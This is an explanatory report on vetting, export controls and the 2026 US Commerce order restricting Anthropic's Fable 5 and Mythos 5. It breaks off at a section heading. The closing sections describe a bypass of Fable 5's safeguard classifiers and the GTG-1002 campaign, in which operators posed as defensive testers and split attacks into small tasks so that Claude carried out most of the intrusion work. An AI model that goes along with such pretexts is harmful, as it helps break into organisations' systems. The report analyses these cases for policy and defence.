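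In 2023 the three men used BlackCat, a ransomware service. Its developers supplied the software and an extortion website, and "affiliates" chose the victims and carried out the attacks. The men agreed to give BlackCat's administrators 20% of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin, which would have left each man roughly $320,000. The targets included medical and engineering firms, and the attacks led to a leak of patient data from a doctor's office, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*.

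Martino also betrayed his own clients. While negotiating for five ransomware victims, he told the attackers how much each client's insurance would cover and what the client was prepared to pay, and BlackCat paid him for the information, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty*. In a hypothetical case, a gang that knows its victim is insured for $3 million has little reason to settle for $500,000.

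Prosecutors charged Goldberg and Martin in 2025, and both pleaded guilty that December. A judge sentenced them to four years each in spring 2026. Goldberg had tried to flee, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries. Martino pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was sentenced to 70 months in July. By then the authorities had seized $10 million of his assets, and the court had scheduled a hearing for September 17 to decide what he owed his victims, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

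The three men were competent, and Martino's clients had authorised him to speak to the criminals on their behalf. The Justice Department has not described how the employers checked the men's honesty. A criminal record check finds people the police have already caught, so it would probably have found nothing on any of them. Martino's employer hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun. The department does not say whether Martin had joined the conspiracy by then, but if he had, a background check on his first day would have been too late.

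Monitoring a negotiator is awkward because talking to criminals is his job. An employer can require him to use a recorded channel and put a colleague on every case, but he can still message the criminals from his own phone. Telling him less would be more effective. If the client's lawyer kept the insurance limit to herself and told the negotiator only what he could offer that day, he would have much less to sell. However, a negotiator who doesn't know the limit may bargain less well for the client.

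These precautions would not have prevented the ransomware attacks, because the men apparently used BlackCat's software and their own skills rather than anything their employers controlled. An employer cannot monitor how its staff use their expertise outside work, but a company that hosts an AI model can at least record what an approved user asks it to do.

After the first guilty pleas, the Department of Justice encouraged businesses to exercise due diligence when hiring outside help with ransomware. This can help them avoid a fraudulent firm, but it is less useful against a dishonest employee of a legitimate firm, particularly for a hospital that has just lost access to its computers and needs help within hours.

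### The selection problem

We know about these cases because people got past whatever checks they faced, misused their access and were caught. Like Herbig's study of American spies, a list of such cases leaves out everyone who hasn't been caught yet. It also leaves out everyone whom vetting rejected or who never applied because they expected to fail, so it is a poor basis for judging how well vetting works.

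Let *M* be the number of people who would misuse access if there were no vetting, *v* the share of them whom vetting rejects or deters, and *d* the share of the remaining misusers whom investigators catch. The number of known cases, *K*, is then:

*K* = *M*(1 − *v*)*d*

Suppose *K* is 3. Vetting might have stopped none of 30 potential misusers, and investigators might have caught a tenth of them. Or vetting might have stopped 90% of 300, and investigators might have caught a tenth of the rest. The public would see three scandals in both examples, although vetting was worthless in the first and prevented 270 cases of misuse in the second. Counting the specialists who were never caught does not solve this, because some of them are undetected misusers and many of the others would have behaved well without vetting.

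The known cases are probably also unrepresentative of misuse, because they were easier to detect. Williams sold eight components over three years, and one of them turned up with another broker. The BlackCat group's victims knew they had been attacked, and Project Raven employed a team whose members could talk. A tester who sold one exploit and then stopped would be much harder to find. Generalising from these cases could make misusers look greedier and more careless than they usually are.

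An employer could gather better evidence, at least about its own staff. Each year it could pick a tenth of them at random and have outsiders examine everything they copied. If the audit found one theft, the best estimate for the whole workforce would be about ten, though with a very wide margin of error. The employer could also plant decoy exploits that alert it when somebody runs them, which would raise the share of thieves it catches. To measure the effect of vetting itself, it would have to compare similar groups under stricter and looser checks, but few employers would willingly use the looser check for people who handle zero-days.

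The cases are more useful as evidence about particular controls. Trenchant's network allowed a manager to take exploits out on a portable drive for three years, which was a serious weakness however many other thieves vetting had turned away.

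## Export controls on intrusion software

Export controls restrict where a tool may go, even if the seller is trustworthy. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of controlled dual-use items and issues export licences for them.

An American exporter first looks for the product on the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) list, then checks whether the entry requires a licence for the destination country. The rules also depend on who will receive the item (the end user) and what they will do with it (the end use). If the sale needs a licence, the exporter can apply for one or look for a licence exception, which BIS's *License Exceptions* defines as permission to export, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise need a licence. Exporters decide for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and face penalties if they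 are wrong.

### A definition that caught the defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on common export lists, which each member writes into its own law. In 2013 the group added items connected with "intrusion software". Britain and France had pressed for new controls after campaigners showed that European surveillance tools had reached governments that used them against dissidents.

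The Wassenaar Arrangement defines intrusion software as software that is designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and that also takes or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems that generate, deliver and direct this software, and the technology (in export law, roughly, know-how) for developing it. They did not control the software itself, which includes many exploits. If they had, a traveller whose phone had spyware on it might have exported a controlled item by crossing a border.

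BIS proposed an American version in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters argued that the entries were too broad and described the technology badly, that defenders would need licences for routine work, and that the control on know-how could cripple research.

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router and wants to send the company's engineers a demonstration and explain how it works. Her explanation could have counted as technology for developing intrusion software, so she might have had to wait for a licence before warning the engineers who could fix the flaw. Google said at the time that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. In Japan, which had already adopted the Wassenaar text, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a 2015 hacking contest because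 complying was difficult.

The United States renegotiated the Wassenaar controls, and the group published the changes in December 2017. The new text describes the controlled systems more narrowly, by referring to "command and control" of intrusion software, and excludes products that only deliver ordinary software updates. It also exempts technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Disclosure means reporting a flaw to those responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them. The exemption would therefore cover the researcher in Texas, but not Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker, because the broker was not responsible for getting the flaws fixed.

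BIS issued a new US cybersecurity export rule in October 2021. The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, and BIS revised it that May (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022, *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*). It included a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which BIS considered necessary to avoid obstructing research and incident response.

The rule does not apply to published software or technology. A developer can put an exploit tool on a public website, where the Chinese police can download it, but may need a licence to send them the same tool privately. The exemption protects open research and limits the rule to tools whose owners want to keep them secret or charge for them.

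### Selling the same tool twice

Suppose a company in Virginia sells a program that builds exploits, delivers them and controls the machines they break into. The program falls under entry 4D004 on the American control list, provided it has none of the encryption features that would move it to a different entry. That entry has its own encryption exception, and Soliman and colleagues explain that BIS closed a loophole in it in May 2022 by adding ACE's restriction on end use.

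The first customer is a private penetration testing firm in Munich. Entry 4D004 normally requires a licence even for Germany, so the exporting company would need ACE to export without one. The current text of *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, does not exclude Germany or its private businesses. But the company may not rely on ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the program to affect information or systems without the permission of the owner, operator or administrator.

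The Munich firm says it attacks only the systems of clients who have hired it, and nothing suggests otherwise, so the exporter can use ACE to send the program the same day without filing anything with BIS. The exporter could not have used ACE if the firm had mentioned wanting to see what a client's competitor was working on.

This condition resembles the authorisation that De Mercurio and Wynn needed in Iowa, but the exporter's check is much weaker. ACE does not require the exporter to see the Munich firm's contracts with its clients. It also does not require anyone to check whether the firm's testers have criminal records or know how to use the program safely.

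The second customer is a police ministry in China. ACE excludes government end users there, so the company has to apply for a licence. BIS and other departments would examine the ministry and its plans, and would very probably refuse the licence. They could consider how the ministry had used similar tools, so a licence application is a more individual check than ACE.

The sale would fall outside ACE even if the ministry said it only wanted to repair a flaw, because the ban on government customers also covers exports connected with vulnerability disclosure. The company could explain the flaw to whoever was responsible for fixing it, since the list exempts technology exchanged for that purpose, but it could not send the program without a licence.

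The table applies ACE to other possible customers for the same program. It uses the country groups the Federal Register lists for Israel in 2021 and assumes that no customer is on a restricted-party list. Even where the answer is yes, the exporter loses the exception if it has reason to expect unauthorised use.

| Customer | Can the company use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Police force in Germany | Yes |
| Private company in Israel | Yes |
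| Police force in Israel | No |
| National incident response team in Israel | Yes, for responding to incidents, disclosing flaws or investigating related crimes |
| Bank in China, even if the state owns it | Yes |
| State-owned airline in China | No |
| Private testing firm in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Anyone in Iran | No |

The Chinese bank qualifies because ACE gives favourable treatment to banks, insurers and civilian hospitals, and does not count them as government end users. These institutions are often attacked, so they have good reason to test their defences. But a state-owned bank could pass the program to the police ministry, and ACE does not require an inspection afterwards. The exporter would break the rules only if it knew, or had reason to know, that this would happen.

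### Nationality, lists and letters

Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule.

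Suppose the Virginia company hires two engineers on work visas, one Chinese and one Iranian. Under ACE, it may show the Chinese engineer the program's source code if she is not acting for the Chinese government and the company has no reason to expect misuse. It would need a licence to show the Iranian the same code. If he had become a Canadian citizen before moving to Virginia, the deemed export rule would treat him as Canadian. The rule would not prevent either engineer from running the finished program at the office, because it covers source code but not object code, the version that a computer runs.

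The deemed export rule uses nationality as a substitute for the kind of evidence a clearance investigation gathers, and a poor one. An employer can check a passport in minutes, while the investigation of Linh, the hypothetical applicant with relatives in Hanoi, took months. But her adjudicator considered what her uncle did for a living and how often she called him. The rule would have treated Williams as a very low risk because he is Australian.

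Other rules restrict what Americans may do, even when no listed item crosses a border. BIS requires US persons to obtain a licence before they support certain weapons programmes or certain countries' military intelligence services. The State Department separately requires a licence to provide defence services, and the Project Raven managers broke that requirement by hacking for the United Arab Emirates without one. These rules also apply to Americans abroad.

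Restricted-party lists name particular companies and people. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List, after concluding that governments had used the companies' spyware against journalists, activists and officials, among others. Since then, anyone sending NSO an item covered by American export rules, such as a US-made server, has needed a licence, with a presumption of denial.

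The listing made supplies harder for NSO to get and discouraged banks and investors from dealing with it, but did not prohibit it from selling spyware to foreign governments. Of these methods, a listing comes closest to judging whether a company can be trusted, because officials base it on what the company has done. However, officials decide without a trial, and the listing applies only to the names on it, so a company's managers can try to continue under another name until officials add that name too.

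BIS can act even faster by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, stating that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic in June 2026.

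A letter is useful when a danger appears suddenly, since a new Wassenaar entry can take years. But a competitor can keep selling a similar product until it gets its own letter from BIS. The letters are also confidential, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether officials have treated similar companies alike.

None of these rules require customers to show competence. A German customer who has never run a penetration test can receive the Virginia company's program under ACE, and might crash a hospital's network while using it in a test the hospital had agreed to.

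### Did the controls slow the spyware trade?

If the controls had worked well, the number of spyware vendors or government customers should have fallen, or prices should have risen. Reliable public figures are scarce because buyers and sellers keep their contracts secret. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 74 governments that bought commercial spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023. Their count shows that the market was large a decade after the Wassenaar decision, but because it is cumulative, it cannot show whether the market would have been larger without controls.

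They also found that 56 of those governments had bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it. Israel is not a member of Wassenaar but has its own export controls, and its defence ministry licensed NSO's sales of the Pegasus spyware. Many of the most controversial sales therefore had official approval. A licensing system lets a government stop a sale, but the government may prefer to please an ally or support an exporter.

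The European cases are more encouraging, though the authorities acted late in both. Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016, after leaked internal files showed it had sold to repressive governments. Its business later passed to Memento Labs, and in 2025 the security company Kaspersky linked Memento's spyware to attacks in Russia and Belarus. In Germany, prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group in 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. The group had become insolvent in 2022, during the investigation.

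The FinFisher case is the better evidence for licensing, because without a licence requirement there would have been no such charge. But the requirement helped to punish the alleged sale without preventing it, and the investigation began after campaigners found the spyware on a website aimed at Turkish opposition supporters and filed a complaint.

NSO's troubles after the 2021 listing are the best evidence that a control can hurt a vendor. In 2022 the company cut about 100 jobs and replaced its chief executive. But it was already heavily in debt, Apple sued it in November 2021, and WhatsApp's earlier lawsuit was moving forward. In the same period, Israel reportedly reduced the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. The listing may have prompted Israel's decision, and if so, its indirect effect could have been larger than that of losing American supplies.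 NSO survived, and in 2025 it confirmed that American investors had bought control of it.

Another vendor, Intellexa, seems to have been more resilient. The Commerce Department listed it in 2023 and the Treasury imposed sanctions in 2024, but Google reported in December 2025 that Intellexa was still using newly discovered flaws to break into phones. These cases suggest that listing or sanctioning a company can damage it badly, but customers who still want spyware can find another supplier.

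There is even less evidence about the American control on intrusion tools. BIS predicted that its 2021 rule would lead to 170 extra licence applications a year. It based 120 of these on records of shipments under existing list entries, most of which also cover other technology. It had no shipment records for the new entries, so it estimated the other 50 from assumed shares of a much larger trade. It put the total paperwork cost at $2,520 a year, or about half an hour's work per application. This leaves out the time exporters spend working out whether they need a licence.

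If the prediction was roughly right, the rule burdened defenders much less than the 2015 proposal would have, but it also affected few sales. A count of applications would leave out sales that companies decided not to attempt, as well as people like Williams, who did not intend to apply.

### Model weights and ECCN 4E091

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to AI model weights. It added an entry to the American control list under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm. It would have required a licence to send the weights anywhere in the world, with exceptions for some recipients.

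The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that model weights were riskier than chips because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. The rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, exempted open-weight models and placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface.

The threshold was based on the computing used for training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer might train a model below the threshold that was very good at writing exploits, and the entry would not have covered it. The exemption for open weights follows the same logic as the one for published hacking tools, since a licence has little purpose once anyone can download the item.

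The entry would hardly have affected customers of a hosted model. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so a customer in another country could have asked the model for an exploit without receiving them. Rozenshtein points out that a control on such weights mainly affects foreign employees who work with them directly.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Rozenshtein wrote that Trump had rescinded the rule as soon as he returned to office, but the Harvard Law Review dated the rescission to May 2025.

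Both were wrong about the legal position. GAO's May decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the announcement had ended enforcement but left the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. The department had added to the confusion by writing that it had "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release and "initiated" one in the PDF. It told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule would remain in the Code until it finished. Entry 4E091 was therefore still in the Code in June 2026, when BIS restricted two of Anthropic's models through an "is informed" letter.

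The formal rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the government had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS removed entry 4E091. The American list therefore no longer has an entry specifically for AI model weights. BIS also removed a related rule that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

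The November rule instead tightened controls on the chips that developers use to train and run models. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, so WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the change a significant policy shift.

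Exporters must now find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in those countries own or control those customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve that warning sign before going ahead, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These checks can identify the company behind a rented server, which is useful because Chinese firms have bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. They reveal much less about which employees use the server or what they ask a model to do.

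## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence, although the models stayed on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and Commerce lifted the last restrictions 18 days later.

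### Launch and shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that blocked most security work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to partners in Project Glasswing as an upgrade to Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

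Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. By Friday the government wanted both models withdrawn. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two accounts of what happened next. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

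Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The letter required an "individually-validated license" before Anthropic transferred either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term "foreign person" excludes US permanent residents but includes companies incorporated abroad. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom the company may have needed to repair the safeguards. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

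The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address shows roughly where a user is, and a payment card shows where she banks, but neither shows her citizenship or whether she has a green card. Many people also use AI models through other companies' products, so Anthropic may not know who they are. Reddie says the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably because it made the order affect every customer.

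### What the two sides said about the bypass

The government gave its side mainly through David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that Amodei refused and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the control. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety. The government had a reason to worry about Fable 5 in particular, because only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking skills that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release widely. A gap in those safeguards could therefore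 matter more than the same gap in a weaker model.

Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known. The company later checked Amazon's report against other models, and less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, but so could all of the other models Anthropic tested, of which there were at least eight. The company stressed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking tasks. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new model.

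Anthropic's evidence is more specific than the government's, but it comes from the company's own tests. It has some outside support. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a security researcher who saw the underlying work considered it defensive research rather than a jailbreak.

Hoefer also identifies a policy disagreement that more testing would not settle. Anthropic's comparison with other models is close to decisive if the government should restrict a model only when it adds to what an adversary can already do, but it hardly matters if a dangerous capability is reason enough. Hoefer supports the stricter view by arguing that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. That argument is much stronger for downloadable weights than for Fable 5, because Anthropic was able to cut off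 access to Fable 5 within hours.

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a concern that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer cautions that this account rested on a single source and that Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

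### From nationality to a list of organisations

The order barred foreigners whom Anthropic or its partners had good reason to trust. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order required Anthropic to get a licence to let the institute's British staff keep using the model. On June 14 more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

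Nationality predicted misuse no better under this order than under the deemed export rule. The letter would have kept the models from Peter Williams, the Australian who sold Trenchant's exploits, but not from Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, the Americans who carried out ransomware attacks.

On June 26 Lutnick partly replaced the nationality rule with a list. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations in Annex A of his new letter or to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable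 5, so a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could apparently use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5, the version meant for the public.

The table follows four hypothetical users through the changes.

| User | After June 12 | After June 26 | From July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American defender at a company in Annex A | Free to use both, but cut off by the shutdown | Mythos 5 | Both |
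| Her Indian colleague on a work visa | Barred without a licence | Mythos 5 | Both |
| American defender at an unlisted company | Free to use both, but cut off by the shutdown | Neither | Fable 5 |
| Foreign Glasswing partner | Barred without a licence | Neither | Fable 5, with Mythos 5 still under discussion |

The list let the Indian defender do the same work as her American colleague, which makes more sense than sorting them by passport. But it left employers to decide whom to trust, and their hiring can fail, as KnowBe4's did. An independent researcher had no employer to put on the list, and she would have the same problem getting a security clearance.

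Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he could change the list "at any time". Commerce does not seem to have published criteria for choosing the organisations, so an excluded company could not tell what it would have to improve. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions in Washington.

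### The conditions for lifting the order

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick publicly confirmed the decision and said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and sends them to the older Opus 4.8, which affects programmers who had no part in the dispute. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Lutnick's Commerce Department, tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted his order, and found both extraordinarily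 strong.

In *Fable is Back*, Alberto quotes the conditions in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and to work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and "future models". Commerce may impose the licence requirement again if Anthropic breaks its commitments or "should circumstances change". Alberto objects that circumstances in AI change constantly, so this condition hardly limits the government. Anthropic separately promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

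Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have argued on June 12 about specific criteria rather than about whether the bypass was serious, although the government would still have had to decide when a score justifies withdrawing a model.

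Foreign partners in Project Glasswing did not regain access to Mythos 5 when the export order was lifted. On June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for them and for some American partners. For the time being, a security team in Tokyo that Anthropic had already vetted could use only the same model, with safeguards, as any subscriber.

### Does using a hosted model count as an export?

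Nobody tested the order's legality in court while it was in force. To defend it, Commerce would have had to establish three things:

1. Export law allows it to control the two models.
2. The provisions it cited allow a ban on all foreign nationals.
3. Letting someone use a hosted model exports the model or, if the user is a foreign national inside the United States, "releases" its technology to that person.

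Commerce has a reasonable case that it can control the models. Export rules have covered software and technical know-how for decades. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), which permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could invoke an exemption for software that is already widely disseminated. But that would be in tension with the company's better argument, that its customers never receive the software.

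The scope of the ban is harder to defend. Lutnick also cited 15 CFR 744.22, which covers military-intelligence users and uses in a defined set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. He wrote that officials feared such users might obtain the models. That could explain a ban on customers in those countries and stricter checks on resellers elsewhere, but the order also applied to civilians in other countries, such as Portugal. The Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. The statute on emerging technology may be the better basis, since it is not limited to military intelligence.

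Most of the legal argument concerns the third point. Rozenshtein, a law professor, says export controls apply most straightforwardly to a model's weights, but a customer in Seoul who asks Fable 5 a question doesn't receive the weights.

For foreign nationals inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the deemed export rule, which covers the release of technology or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review, a user's access to Fable 5 probably does not qualify, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, since it does not reveal the technology.

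BIS gave a similar reason for not applying its rules to cloud computing. In guidance that WilmerHale quotes, it said the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The comparison is imperfect because a customer who rents a bare server usually brings her own program, while a Fable 5 customer relies on the provider's most advanced technology. Software that runs on the seller's servers is a closer precedent, and Rozenshtein writes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use it.

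Commerce could answer that heavy use of a model amounts to taking part of it. In distillation, a developer sends a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review replies that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, though laboriously, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a conversation with Fable 5 a controlled release.

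The object-code analogy works only inside the United States, because sending object code to another country can still be an export. But Fable 5's customers receive less than a buyer of object code, since they get no copy of any program. Distillation requires a great many questions, so Anthropic could guard against it by limiting or monitoring heavy use without barring someone who asks ten questions a day.

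Rozenshtein also suggests that the model's answers may themselves be exports. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. If a customer in Munich got instructions from Fable 5 for building a program that delivers exploits and controls the machines they break into, those instructions might qualify as technology, and the customer would undoubtedly have received them. The Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help to build. Answers that the model has not yet generated are also, at most, potential access.

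This theory could support a control on dangerous answers, but hardly one on harmless answers such as recipes or translations. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign use would need the further justification that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. The dispute about Amazon's finding would therefore matter in court as well as in policy.

The two analyses differ less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "at least facially plausible", while the Harvard Law Review considers the order's backing "novel and uncertain", but both doubt that remote use is an export. Rozenshtein also wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to infer which powers Commerce was using. On the arguments so far, Commerce could probably control the models' weights and might be able to control some of their answers. The order instead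 restricted access to the models, where Commerce's case is weakest.

The government might not have fared better under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Treasury uses for sanctions. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, but the act protects the exchange of "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

### The lawsuit, the bill and the November rule

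Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a judge to cancel the order, saying it caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

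Commerce lifted the order a week later, and the court does not seem to have ruled in the case since. A court may dismiss such a claim as moot because there is no longer an order to cancel. Legion could reply that Commerce has expressly kept the right to reimpose the requirement, and American courts do not always drop a case just because the defendant has stopped the challenged conduct.

Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled items over a network. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the announcement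 from McCormick's office, notes that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access.

The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed new authority. That makes the June order harder to defend, although an agency can ask Congress to confirm a power it thinks it already has. Even if the bill passed, Commerce would still have to show that a particular model was a controlled item.

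The November rule on advanced chips does not restrict who may use a hosted model, although BIS (2026) announced it as a rule on remote access to "American Super Intelligence Technology". Commerce does not appear to have issued another export order on access to a particular AI model since June. Unless Congress acts, Commerce would probably have to restrict the next model as it restricted Fable 5, with a letter to a single company.

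## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the safeguard classifiers on Claude for people and organisations that pass the company's checks. Anthropic makes most decisions alone and involves the US government only in reviews for the highest level of access.

### Spies who posed as testers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude for espionage. Anthropic believes that the Chinese state sponsors the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to exploiting a flaw in it.

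Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing. They also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a server or trying a password. Anthropic detected the group because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts and notified affected organisations. Only Anthropic can see what the operators typed, so outsiders have to rely on its account.

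To stop such a group, a company has to check outside the conversation whether a user really is a tester. It also has to look at a user's requests together, because each may seem harmless on its own.

### From invited partners to an application form

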